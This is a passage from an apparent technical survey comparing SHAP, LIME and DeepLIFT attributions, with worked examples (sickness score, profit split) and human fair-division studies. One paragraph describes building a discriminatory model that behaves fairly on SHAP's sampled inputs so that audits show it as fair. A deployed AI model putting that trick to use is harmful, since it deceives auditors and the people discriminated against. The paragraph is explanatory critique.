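Under the conditional convention, a cough is a sure sign of fever, so learning about the cough raises the expected output to 1, and fever and cough get 0.25 each. Under the marginal convention, learning about the cough doesn't change the chance of fever, so fever gets 0.5 and cough gets 0.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal answer is the right one. They distinguish a patient's real symptoms from the values fed into the model. Real symptoms may cause each other or share a cause, but the model's output depends only on its inputs. One can set any input without changing the others, so setting cough to 1 does not set fever to 1. In causal inference, this is called an intervention, and its expected result is exactly the marginal average. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is better than their definition, and Janzing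 and colleagues worry that researchers trying to improve SHAP will make it worse by bringing the two closer together.

The main objection to the marginal convention is that it needs outputs for unrealistic cases, here a patient who has a cough without a fever. The example's model gives a sensible output, but a model trained on real patients could output anything, because its training data included no such case. Kumar and colleagues describe a way to exploit this, which other researchers demonstrated in 2020. Someone can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP's sampling creates, so that the explanations make it look fair. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for the conditional version, says that marginal values are known to mislead when features depend strongly on each other. Enouen and Liu similarly object that marginal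 values put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data.

There is also a case for the conditional convention. A lender's model might ignore race but still treat racial groups differently because it uses postcode, which is a proxy for race. An auditor looking for this would want race to get some credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could instead see credit for a protected feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Whether the credit misleads an auditor depends on what they think it measures.

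Conditional values also have practical problems. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditional values calculated directly from the training data still gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten features identical credit. Every value would then be unique, so any one feature would identify the patient and therefore the prediction. Whichever feature joined first would get all the credit, and each feature joins first equally often. Smoothing the data helps, but the answer then depends on the amount of smoothing.

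Duplicated features also cause problems. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the conditional credit of the other features, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In the 2018 disease-risk tree, fever and cough originally get 30 each. If we add a third feature, "coughs at night", that always has the same value as cough, their formula gives fever 33.3 and the two cough features 13.3 each.

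*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which the payoff reflects how the features affect each other in the real world. In Janzing and colleagues' example, if fever causes the cough, giving someone a cough does not give them a fever, so the cough gets 0. If the cough causes the fever, the cough gets 0.25. This approach is appealing, but calculating the attribution requires knowing which symptom causes which.

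Recent work has not settled the dispute. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) describe it as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", a phrase from a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen and colleagues. They compare eight versions of the Shapley value in a trial with fraud analysts. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. But Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method from the 2017 paper, calculates the marginal version, so two people who both say they used SHAP may have answered different questions.

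The human studies can't help decide between the two conventions, because the conventions agree on every problem in them. To separate them, a problem needs features that depend on each other and also play different roles in the model. Making the symptoms in the sickness problem depend on each other would therefore not have been enough. In a population where half the people have both symptoms and half have neither, the base value is 1 and both conventions give fever and cough 0.5 each. (Sarpong and Commey write that the two payoffs agree only when features are independent. The payoffs do differ here, but the attributions are the same.)

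The closest thing to relevant evidence is the headache example from 2019. The trees did not use the headache, and participants apparently gave it no credit, which matches the marginal convention. But the reference population treated the symptoms as independent, so the headache also gets no credit under the conditional convention. It would be more useful to describe the model that depends only on fever, explain that everyone with a cough also has a fever, and ask how much credit the cough deserves. I would guess that most people who understood the model would say none.

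## How LIME reaches its answer, and why it differs

LIME and SHAP both use the model's outputs on copies of the input with some features switched off. SHAP averages the change in output when each feature is switched on, over all the orders in which the features can be switched on. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs, and its attributions depend on how much weight each copy gets in the fit. On the sickness score, changing only these weights can move the attribution for a fever anywhere between −3 and 5.

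### Fitting a linear model to altered copies

The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. Make copies of the input with a random selection of its features switched off. In a text, this means leaving out words, and in an image, greying out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which features are on, with a penalty that keeps it simple.
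5. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the attributions.

In symbols, the explanation is the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output on the copy z, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros showing which features are on in that copy. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the copy to the original and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the 2016 paper, the penalty Ω(g) is a hard limit on how many features can have a coefficient. One regression picks the features and a second sets their coefficients.

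The open-source version for tabular data differs in several ways. According to LIME's documentation, it makes 5,000 copies, uses Euclidean distance, and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. It uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and reports at most ten features. It also divides each numerical feature into quartiles and counts a feature as "on" in a copy if its value falls in the same quartile as in the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that with 5,000 copies the ridge penalty makes virtually no difference unless the kernel is narrow.

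The choice of bins can change LIME's answer a lot, even for a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for such a model, a feature's coefficient is its weight in the model times the difference between the feature's average in the input's own bin and its average across the other bins. Suppose that flats are spread evenly between 20 and 100 square metres and that the model adds 10 to the rent for each square metre. A flat of 65 square metres falls in the third quartile, where the average size is 70. The average across the other three bins is 56.7, so LIME gives size a coefficient of 133, as it does for every flat between 60 and 80 square metres. With five bins instead of four, the flat falls in the middle bin and size gets 0. SHAP would give size 50, because the flat is 5 square metres larger than average.

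Symptoms are either present or absent, so they need no bins, and the problems in the human studies avoid this difficulty.

### The sickness score and the profit

The sickness score has only four combinations of fever and cough, so we can do LIME's regression by hand. We calculated the results below from the rules of the two 2017 problems, using a regression without a penalty. They are not figures from the user studies.

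A fever changes the score by −3 if the patient already has a cough and by 5 if not. LIME's coefficient for fever is a weighted average of these two changes. If each symptom removed multiplies a copy's weight by w, the coefficient is

(−3 + 5w) / (1 + w)

Cough gets the same coefficient. With w = 1, all four combinations count equally and each symptom gets 1, as under SHAP. With w = ½, the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and each symptom gets −⅓. As w approaches 0, only the copies missing a single symptom still matter, and the coefficient approaches −3. The coefficient changes sign at w = 0.6.

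The profit works the same way. The best man adds $5, or $1 if the second man is there. The second man adds $4, or nothing if the best man is there.

| Weight multiplier for each feature removed (w) | Credit for fever and for cough | Base value | Score the explanation gives the patient | Profit shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | $3, $2, $0 |
| ½ | −⅓ | 32/9 | 26/9 | $2.33, $1.33, $0 |
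| Close to 0 | −3 | 8 | 2 | $1, $0, $0 |

With equal weights, LIME's attributions are identical to SHAP's on both problems, so they would have matched the most common human answers just as well. They still lack local accuracy. The base value is 2, so the explanation gives the patient a score of 4 when the model gives 2. Narrowing the kernel corrects the patient's score but raises the base value to 8, although a healthy patient scores 0 and nobody scores more than 5. The linear model has three numbers to fit four outputs, and the weights determine how the error is divided among them.

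Equal weights give the same credits as SHAP for any number of features, as long as no more than two interact at a time. The credits can differ when three or more features have a joint effect. In the study-room example, where a book, a desk and a lamp together add 2 to the output, the desk's credit is 0.5 with equal weights, but its Shapley value is 0.67.

Lundberg and Lee do not give a kernel width for their user studies, and small details of the setup could have changed the result. With three symptoms, counting congestion, LIME's default width is 1.30. The weight formula in the 2016 paper then makes w 0.55, and LIME gives fever and cough −0.15 each. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the formula in the software has an extra 2 in the denominator of the exponent, which raises w to 0.74 and the values for fever and cough to 0.41 each.

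Those figures assume equal numbers of copies for each combination of symptoms, but the software sets each yes-or-no feature to "yes" as often as it is "yes" in the training data. If only a tenth of patients had each symptom, most copies would lack both, and the software's formula would give fever and cough almost 4 each. The negative values in the 2017 chart therefore result from the specific kernel and mix of copies used, as well as from LIME's general approach.

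Aslansefat and colleagues also fault LIME for giving congestion a slightly negative value. An exact fit to all the combinations would give congestion 0. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that unused features get 0 apart from noise in the random copies, so noise probably explains the negative value.

### Small changes and shares of a total

Lundberg and Lee attribute LIME's "unintuitive behavior" to badly chosen weights. The negative values are wrong if they are meant to divide up the score. A patient with no symptoms scores 0 and this patient scores 2, so the symptoms must account for an increase of 2. Someone who read that fever contributed −3 might also conclude that fever always makes patients healthier.

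But −3 also describes the model correctly, since the score would rise from 2 to 5 if this patient's cough cleared up. For someone who wants to know what would happen without the cough, −3 is more useful than SHAP's 1, which they could easily take to mean that the score would fall. The 2017 participants were dividing a total, so their answers are little evidence of how well LIME describes the effect of removing a symptom.

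LIME's stated purpose supports this second reading. Ribeiro and colleagues want explanations to match how the model behaves near the input, and they do not require the attributions to add up. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites a result by Agarwal and colleagues that a variant of LIME for continuous features gives, on average, the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over slightly altered inputs. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly, not what share of the output comes from that input.

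Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, rounded people's ages before passing them to a model that predicts whether somebody earns over $50,000. The rounding changed some predictions slightly. The more a prediction changed, the more SHAP's credit for age tended to change (the correlation was 0.42 to 0.76, depending on the rounding), but for LIME the correlation was only about 0.1. We would expect this if SHAP divides up the output while LIME estimates slopes. Patel cautions that LIME's linear fit may also have smoothed over the steps that the rounding created.

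LIME's default settings weaken this defence because they don't concentrate on small changes. At the default kernel width, a copy that differs from the original in every feature gets 41% of the weight of an identical copy, however many features there are. The software also draws copies from the whole range of the data unless the user sets it to sample near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg show that as the kernel widens, each coefficient comes to depend on the difference between the model's average output with that feature held in its bin and its average output overall. That is a comparison with the whole dataset, so it isn't local.

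At intermediate widths, it's hard to say what the coefficient measures. No patient's score changes by a third of a point when a symptom appears or disappears, and two credits of −⅓ don't add up to a score of 2. Anyone who wants to know the effect of removing the cough can remove it and run the model again, which gives an exact answer without a kernel. So the second reading can justify a negative sign for this patient, but it justifies the number only when the kernel is so narrow that LIME does little more than remove one feature at a time.

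### From LIME to Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee worked out how to set up LIME's regression so that it returns Shapley values. The penalty has to go, and each copy needs the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where M is the number of features, s is the number switched on in the copy, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. These weights are the Shapley kernel, and the method that uses them is Kernel SHAP.

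When every feature is on or every feature is off, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the explanation has to match the model exactly in those two cases. The base value is the output with every feature off, and the attributions have to sum to the difference between that value and the output with every feature on, which restores local accuracy.

For the sickness score, the base value must be 0 and the two credits must sum to 2. The regression then chooses the credits that come closest to the scores for a single symptom, by minimising

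(5 − φ₁)² + (5 − φ₂)²

The best fit Kernel SHAP can find is 1 and 1, which is still poor. The explanation gives a patient with only a fever a score of 1, while the model gives 5. Kernel SHAP matches the model exactly for the original patient but is off by 4 for both of the nearest copies. Local accuracy guarantees a match only at the input itself, whereas LIME was designed to describe the model's behavior around the input.

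The two kernels also have different shapes. With ten features, the Shapley kernel gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy with one feature missing, 0.0014 to a copy with five missing, and 0.1 again to a copy with nine missing. LIME's weight falls with every feature removed. The Shapley kernel is symmetric because the Shapley value counts what a feature adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last equally.

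Lundberg and Lee argue that LIME's usual choices violate local accuracy, consistency or both. In the two worked problems, only local accuracy fails. Each coefficient is a weighted average of what the feature adds to different combinations of features, and the weights don't depend on the model, so the coefficient can't fall when all of those contributions rise. But limiting the number of features can break consistency. A feature might contribute more than before and still drop out of the explanation because the contributions of other features have grown even more.

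Dropping the penalty removes that problem, but Patel reports that Kernel SHAP's default settings can bring it back. They select features automatically and can set some attributions to exactly zero, which can stop the attributions from adding up. Patel turned off automatic selection before the comparison with LIME.

### The kernel width has no agreed value

LIME's objective does not determine the kernel width, σ. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to a model trained on wine data, using a range of widths and repeating each explanation 100 times. As the width changed, the coefficient of at least one feature changed from positive to negative, so whether LIME showed that feature raising or lowering the prediction depended on the width.

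Interactions are one reason for this sensitivity. In the sickness problem, a fever adds 5 in one situation and −3 in another, and the kernel width determines the mix of the two. If a fever added the same amount in both situations, every mix would give the same result. This fits Garreau and von Luxburg's finding that the width has no effect on the coefficients when the model is linear.

They recommend a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory. With a narrow kernel, few copies have much weight, so random differences between copies matter more and the ridge penalty becomes important. At extremely small widths, the penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, so the software would not return −3, the value that the unpenalised sum approaches. But a wide kernel gives up much of the locality that originally made LIME attractive.

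Researchers have not agreed on how to resolve this trade-off. *Green LIME* (2025) says the choice of width is still under discussion, and that one method for optimising it requires running LIME many times, which takes a lot of computation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the width is especially hard to tune when there are many features.

### Different runs give different numbers

LIME picks its copies at random, so explaining the same prediction twice can give different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies less weight. Later measurements suggest it is noticeably less robust than Kernel SHAP, which also uses random samples.

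Patel explained predictions for 120 people several times, changing only the random numbers. Between two runs of LIME, age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for Kernel SHAP. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. These differences between runs are small, and the three most important features usually stayed the same. Kernel SHAP also used far more computation. It evaluated 1,500 combinations of features, each averaged over 40 people from the data, which required about 60,000 model outputs, compared with 5,000 for LIME.

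LIME's fit in the same experiment is more worrying. The typical linear model explained only about 55% of the weighted variation in the outputs it was meant to imitate, and a fifth of them explained less than half. LIME could therefore produce almost the same coefficients over many runs even if its linear model describes the original model badly.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) gave SHAP and LIME the same number of samples. They explained 50 predictions on each of four datasets, running each method 50 times per prediction, and measured how far down the list of features the ranking remained reliable. For random forests, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on every prediction in two datasets, and on 96% and 74% of predictions in the others. The 74% came from heart disease data, where LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 36% of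 predictions. This is good evidence that SHAP's rankings are more repeatable, but not that they are more accurate, since a method that always returned the same list of numbers would also be perfectly repeatable.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, so more copies make its results steadier. Aslansefat and colleagues describe two variants meant to reduce this instability in other ways. S-LIME determines how many copies a stable explanation needs, and BayLIME combines the fit with prior knowledge.

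LIME and SHAP estimate different quantities, so LIME's values don't necessarily converge on SHAP's. Lundberg and Lee compared the methods on two decision trees, repeating the estimates 200 times at each of a range of sample sizes, and found that LIME's values could differ significantly from the Shapley values.

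## How DeepLIFT reaches its answer, and why it differs

SHAP and LIME need only a model's outputs, so they work on any model. DeepLIFT works backward through the layers of a neural network, and its answer depends on the rule it applies wherever the network isn't linear. Shrikumar and colleagues described two such rules in 2017. If the profit story is written as a small network, one rule gives the best man all $5, and the other splits it into $3 and $2, as SHAP does.

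### Passing a difference back through the layers

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. The most common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and again on the reference, so every neuron has an activation and a reference activation. The difference between the two is written Δ. DeepLIFT then divides the output's difference, Δt, among the neurons xᵢ of an earlier layer so that their contributions C add up to it:

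Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is the same as local accuracy with the output at the reference as the base value. Sarpong and Commey point out that other methods for neural networks also have this property, and that the methods, including DeepLIFT, differ in how they distribute the difference.

To carry contributions across several layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference:

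m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

It resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the reference instead of a tiny step. Multipliers also combine across layers as gradients do, by a chain rule:

m(Δx, Δz) = Σⱼ m(Δx, Δyⱼ) × m(Δyⱼ, Δz)

A single backward pass through the network therefore gives the contributions of all the inputs, which makes DeepLIFT very fast.

DeepLIFT uses rules to set the multiplier at each step. The Linear rule covers weighted sums and sets the multiplier to the weight. The Rescale rule covers functions with one input, such as the ReLU, and sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx.

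Shrikumar and colleagues use a small example to show why they prefer differences from a reference to gradients. A network adds two inputs and caps the total at 1. Both inputs are 1 and their references are 0. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is 0, so methods based on removal or gradients give neither input any credit. DeepLIFT divides the change in the output, 1, by the change in the total, 2, to get a multiplier of ½, and credits each input with ½.

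### Two rules for the same ReLU

A ReLU can also compute the larger of two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + relu(a − b)

In the profit story, a is 5, b is 4 and both references are 0. The ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, so its multiplier under the Rescale rule is 1. The man with 5 contributes 5 through the ReLU. The man with 4 contributes 4 directly and −4 through the ReLU, for a total of 0.

The trouble is that the ReLU received 5 from one man and −4 from the other, and the Rescale rule uses only the net change of 1. The RevealCancel rule keeps the positive part Δx⁺ and the negative part Δx⁻ separate. It treats them as two players and gives each its average effect over the two orders of joining. For the positive part, with x⁰ as the reference activation, this is

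Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two parts. Here they come to

Δy⁺ = ½ (5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 3

Δy⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 5) = −2

| Route | Man who scored 5 | Man who scored 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 4 |
| Through the ReLU, Rescale | 5 | −4 |
| **Total, Rescale** | **5** | **0** |
| Through the ReLU, RevealCancel | 3 | −2 |
| **Total, RevealCancel** | **3** | **2** |

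We calculated these values from the published formulas rather than taking them from the user study. The man who scored 0 has the same score as his reference, so he gets nothing under either rule.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the minimum of two inputs. The Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, while RevealCancel splits it equally. For inputs of 5 and 4, Rescale gives 0 and 4, and RevealCancel gives 2 and 2. This is equivalent to the profit example, because the maximum and minimum of two numbers add up to their sum. Subtracting each man's share of the minimum from his score splits the profit into 5 and 0 under Rescale, and 3 and 2 under RevealCancel.

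Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale answer misleading because it hides that both inputs matter. But they don't recommend using RevealCancel everywhere. Some neurons respond only above a threshold, and input below it may be noise. Rescale gives that noise no credit, while RevealCancel may give it some. They found that using Rescale in the early layers and RevealCancel in the later one reduced noise for a network that classified DNA sequences. A DeepLIFT attribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule and reference were used.

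### Which DeepLIFT the 2017 study tested

Neither rule covers max pooling directly, because a max-pooling step has several inputs. The first DeepLIFT paper, by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), *Not Just A Black Box*, had a separate rule for it. The largest input gets a multiplier of Δy/Δx and every other input gets 0, so the best man takes the whole $5. (The printed formula also fails when there is a tie. If the top two men both scored 4, each would get the full $4.)

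By 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed max operations as an open question and wanted something better than "simply using the gradients". Gradients also give the best man $5 here, because the profit rises by $1 for each extra question he gets right and doesn't respond to small changes in the other scores. Either published version of DeepLIFT would therefore give him everything, unless someone first rewrote the maximum using a ReLU.

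When two numbers are multiplied together, the 2016 paper splits their joint effect equally, so winner-takes-all was not a general principle of the method. In the rent example, an equal split would give size and floor 30 each of the extra 60, as the Shapley value does.

Lundberg and Lee don't state the values they plotted for DeepLIFT in their text, but the evidence suggests they were $5, $0 and $0. They write that they tested DeepLIFT "as originally demonstrated", and they present SHAP's result as an answer to the open problem of max pooling. Their 2016 paper, which cites only the older version of DeepLIFT, had already said that the two methods differ on the maximum function.

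So the human answers are evidence against DeepLIFT's stopgap for handling a maximum, not against its RevealCancel rule, which would have matched SHAP exactly on this problem if the maximum had been written with ReLUs.

The sickness score has no DeepLIFT result to compare, because Lundberg and Lee gave it as a rule and not as a network. DeepLIFT needs a network, and many networks produce the same scores. A simple one is

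score = 5 × (fever + cough) − 8 × relu(fever + cough − 1)

When a patient with both symptoms is compared with a healthy reference, the ReLU's input rises by 2 and its output by 1, so its multiplier is ½. Each symptom gets 5 − 8 × ½ = 1, the same as under SHAP. Both rules give this answer because both symptoms push the ReLU in the same direction.

Another network produces the same scores for all four combinations of symptoms:

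score = 5 × fever + 5 × relu(cough − 2 × fever) − 3 × relu(fever + cough − 1)

In this network, the Rescale rule gives fever 3.5 and cough −1.5, while RevealCancel still gives each 1. SHAP gives the same values for both networks, since it uses only their outputs for these patients. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), DeepLIFT can treat equivalent features differently because its multipliers depend on the learned weights and on the paths from each feature to the output. A DeepLIFT bar for the sickness score would have depended on the researchers' choice of network as well as on the method.

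### Max SHAP and Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed two methods relevant to this problem. One, Max SHAP, is a faster way to calculate the exact Shapley values of a maximum. It sorts the inputs, then calculates how likely each one is to raise the maximum when the inputs are added in random order.

Deep SHAP keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but takes the multipliers from Shapley values:

m = φ / (x − E[x])

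Here φ is the Shapley value of an input to one component of the network, and E[x] is that input's average, used as the reference. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for weighted sums, max pooling and functions with one input. The chain rule then combines them into attributions for the whole network. This replaces DeepLIFT's winner-takes-all rule with one that divides the maximum as Max SHAP does.

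Deep SHAP is exact for the profit story with a reference of zero, because the whole model is one maximum. It is generally only approximate when nonlinear components are stacked. Suppose the third man had scored 2 instead of 0. A network could find the best score in one step or in two, and by our arithmetic Deep SHAP's answer depends on which:

| How the network finds the maximum | Scored 5 | Scored 4 | Scored 2 |
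|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores in one step (exact) | $2.67 | $1.67 | $0.67 |
| 5 against 4, then the winner against 2 | $2.40 | $1.60 | $1.00 |
| 4 against 2, then the winner against 5 | $3.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |

In the second row, the last step compares 5 with 2 and assigns $4 to the winner of the first step and $1 to the man who scored 2. The first step split its output of 5 between the top two men as 3 and 2, so the chain rule splits the $4 between them in the same ratio.

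That is wrong because the last step's output doesn't change in proportion to its inputs. When the man who scored 2 is present, the first 2 points of anyone else's score add nothing. Lundberg and Lee call this part of Deep SHAP a "linear approximation".

Not all researchers use Shapley values to divide the credit for a maximum among its inputs. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also bases its attributions on game theory, but its max-pooling rule still gives all the credit to the largest input.

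### Turning an 8 into a 3

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods without human judges, using a test and a trained handwritten-digit network from the DeepLIFT paper. The test takes an image of an 8 and erases the pixels that, according to the attributions, contribute most to classifying the image as an 8 rather than a 3. It erases up to 20% of the image, or 157 pixels, and measures how far the network's log-odds shift from 8 towards 3. A large shift suggests that the method found pixels the network relied on.

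Shrikumar and colleagues ran their tests on 1,000 images of the original digit. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than the gradient-based methods, and switching layers to the Rescale rule made it worse. Lundberg and Lee used 20 images to compare the original DeepLIFT, the new DeepLIFT, SHAP and LIME. They estimated SHAP with Kernel SHAP, and used 50,000 samples each for SHAP and LIME. They also improved LIME's performance by changing it to treat each pixel as a separate feature. They concluded that methods closer to the Shapley value did better, though they show the results only in a chart.

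Twenty images is a small sample, and some of the gap between the methods could come from the choice of layer to explain. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the layer just before the final probabilities, while SHAP and LIME explained the model's output. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the earlier layer because probabilities can't go above 1. If one feature alone is enough to push a probability from 0.5 almost to 1, it gets a credit of about 0.5. If a second feature is just as strong, each gets about 0.25, although the evidence has doubled.

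The network also had no max pooling, because Shrikumar and colleagues had replaced the pooling layers with another kind of step. The new DeepLIFT's advantage over the original therefore can't come from better treatment of the maximum. The digit test supports the Shapley value through RevealCancel's handling of inputs that cancel out, while the profit story supports it through the division of a maximum, so neither result can be used to check the other.

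Marcinkevičs and Vogt class the original digit test as functionally grounded evaluation, which uses a formal measure instead of human subjects. A method scores well on this test if removing all the pixels it picks changes the prediction. In the profit story, people had to divide a total. A method could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

### How close the rules come to Shapley values

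Lundberg and Lee had briefly described DeepLIFT as an approximation to SHAP. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) worked out the connection for each rule. For a neuron that adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU, the Rescale rule treats all the inputs as one player, computes that player's credit exactly, and divides it among the inputs in proportion to what each added to the total. RevealCancel does the same with two players, one for the positive inputs and one for the negative.

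This explains the results for the profit. With two men pushing in opposite directions, RevealCancel's two players are the two men, so its answer is exact. With more inputs, each player stands for a group of them, and the proportional division within each group is only an approximation. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that the inputs can be divided into more groups, but that the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

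The 2019 paper includes a small test of each rule's accuracy against exact SHAP values. The function was relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with 100 samples, inputs drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000, and a reference of zero. A modified form of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than Rescale did, and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel. RevealCancel was designed for inputs that cancel out, as large inputs of both signs often do, so the test probably overstates the gain on ordinary networks.

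The 2019 paper also corrects a mistake in the original Deep SHAP, which used a single reference made of each feature's average. That reference works for linear models but not in general. Suppose that, in the first sickness network above, half of all patients have a fever and, independently, half have a cough. The average patient then has half a fever and half a cough. The network gives this impossible patient a score of 5, but the average score of real patients is 3. Deep SHAP would start from 5 and give each symptom −1.5, but the SHAP value for this population is −0.5.

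The fix is to compute attributions against each reference separately and then average them. For a patient with both symptoms, fever gets an attribution of 1 against a healthy patient, −3 against a patient with only a cough, and 0 against either kind of patient with a fever. The average is −0.5, which is the correct value. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), the version of Deep SHAP in the shap package works this way, with one backward pass for each reference.

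A single reference can also hide features completely. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's predictions for images of black objects, including a horse and an ostrich. With an all-black image as the reference, dark pixels got little credit because they barely differed from it. Using 1,000 random training images as references gave the dark pixels substantial credit. They found these attributions more sensible, which is a judgement of plausibility.

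Averaging over references doesn't remove the error from the chain rule. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues describes DeepLIFT's results as biased estimates of Shapley values. Unlike the sampling noise in Kernel SHAP, this bias doesn't shrink with more computation. The 2021 paper acknowledges that Deep SHAP may give different attributions to networks that compute the same function. It recommends the method for finding faults in models and generating scientific hypotheses, and suggests exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

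The size of the bias on a realistic network has been hard to measure because exact SHAP values for neural networks take too long to compute. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that researchers have therefore tested estimators on toy-sized networks or on other kinds of model. Their algorithm calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a SHAP value. It divides the possible groups of features into batches, bounds how much a feature can add to any group in each batch, and keeps splitting the batches until the bounds are close enough. Researchers can use these bounds to check Deep SHAP on larger problems than before, although the running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

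## Whether people who understand a model give one answer

Scoring SHAP, LIME or DeepLIFT against people makes sense only if people who understand a model give roughly the same answer. SHAP's developers mostly reported just the most common answer to each question, which doesn't show how much people disagreed. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar task, in which participants learn exactly how a joint result depends on each contributor and then divide money or rate responsibility. Participants agree well when the contributors are interchangeable, but much less when they aren't.

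### Dividing earnings among three people

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people to divide money that they would not receive themselves. In each of seven games, participants saw what each pair of three recipients could earn together and what all three could earn, then divided the full amount among the three. Nobody could earn anything alone. These amounts are all the Shapley value needs, so participants had the same information as the formula.

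Different people took part in each of three versions. In one, the recipients answered trivia questions to win imaginary objects, and matching objects, such as a left and a right shoe, had a cash value. In another, the recipients got the same objects at random. The last version replaced the recipients with invented musicians who could play as a duo or a trio, and multiplied all the amounts by ten.

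286 people made these decisions in sessions at Brown University. Only 12 of them chose an unequal split in the game where all three recipients were interchangeable, and de Clippel and Rozen left those 12 out of the analysis. People disagreed much more in the other six games. In one, recipients 1 and 2 earn $60 together and recipient 3 adds nothing to any group. In another, recipient 1 earns $40 with either or both of the others, who earn nothing without recipient 1.

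| Rule or group | Recipient 3 adds nothing | Recipient 1 is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $20, $20, $20 | $13.33, $13.33, $13.33 |
| Shapley value | $30, $30, $0 | $26.67, $6.67, $6.67 |
| Average, objects won in a quiz | $24.30, $24.36, $11.34 | $17.70, $11.42, $10.88 |
| Average, objects given at random | $22.94, $24.06, $13.00 | $18.33, $11.15, $10.53 |
| Average, musicians (divided by ten) | $24.85, $25.61, $9.54 | $21.69, $8.93, $9.38 |

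The averages fall between equal shares and the Shapley value, and De Clippel and Rozen describe them as a weighted mix of the two. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both versions with objects and 0.61 with musicians. This formula accounts for over 97% of the variation in the averages in each version.

On average, people respected symmetry, and additivity held in most comparisons. For example, one game paid $30 more than another, but only if all three recipients worked together. Additivity requires each recipient's share to be $10 higher in that game, and the average shares were higher by about that much. But people clearly broke the axiom that someone who contributes nothing should get nothing.

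These averages combine several different answers. In the quiz version of the game where recipient 3 adds nothing, 41% of people divided the money equally and 35% gave recipient 3 nothing. Taking the most common answer as the consensus, as SHAP's developers did, would have given equal shares. In the version about musicians, 26% divided the money equally, 27% gave the third musician nothing, and 41% chose something in between, often giving the third musician $100 of the $600. The story changed people's answers even though the structure of the problem stayed the same.

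Some people also seem to have followed a principle other than equality or the Shapley value. In another game, musician 1 could earn $400 with either of the others, the other two could earn $200 together, and the trio could earn $500. The Shapley values are about $233, $133 and $133, but 21 of the 85 participants chose $300, $100 and $100. Under that division, each pair gets exactly what it could have earned without the third musician, so no pair would gain by leaving. Someone who fully understood the game could reasonably choose it.

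### What each person could earn alone

The profit story from 2017 differs from these games because each man has his own score, so alone the three would make $5, $4 and nothing. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) varied what people could earn alone and found that this had a large effect on how rewards were divided.

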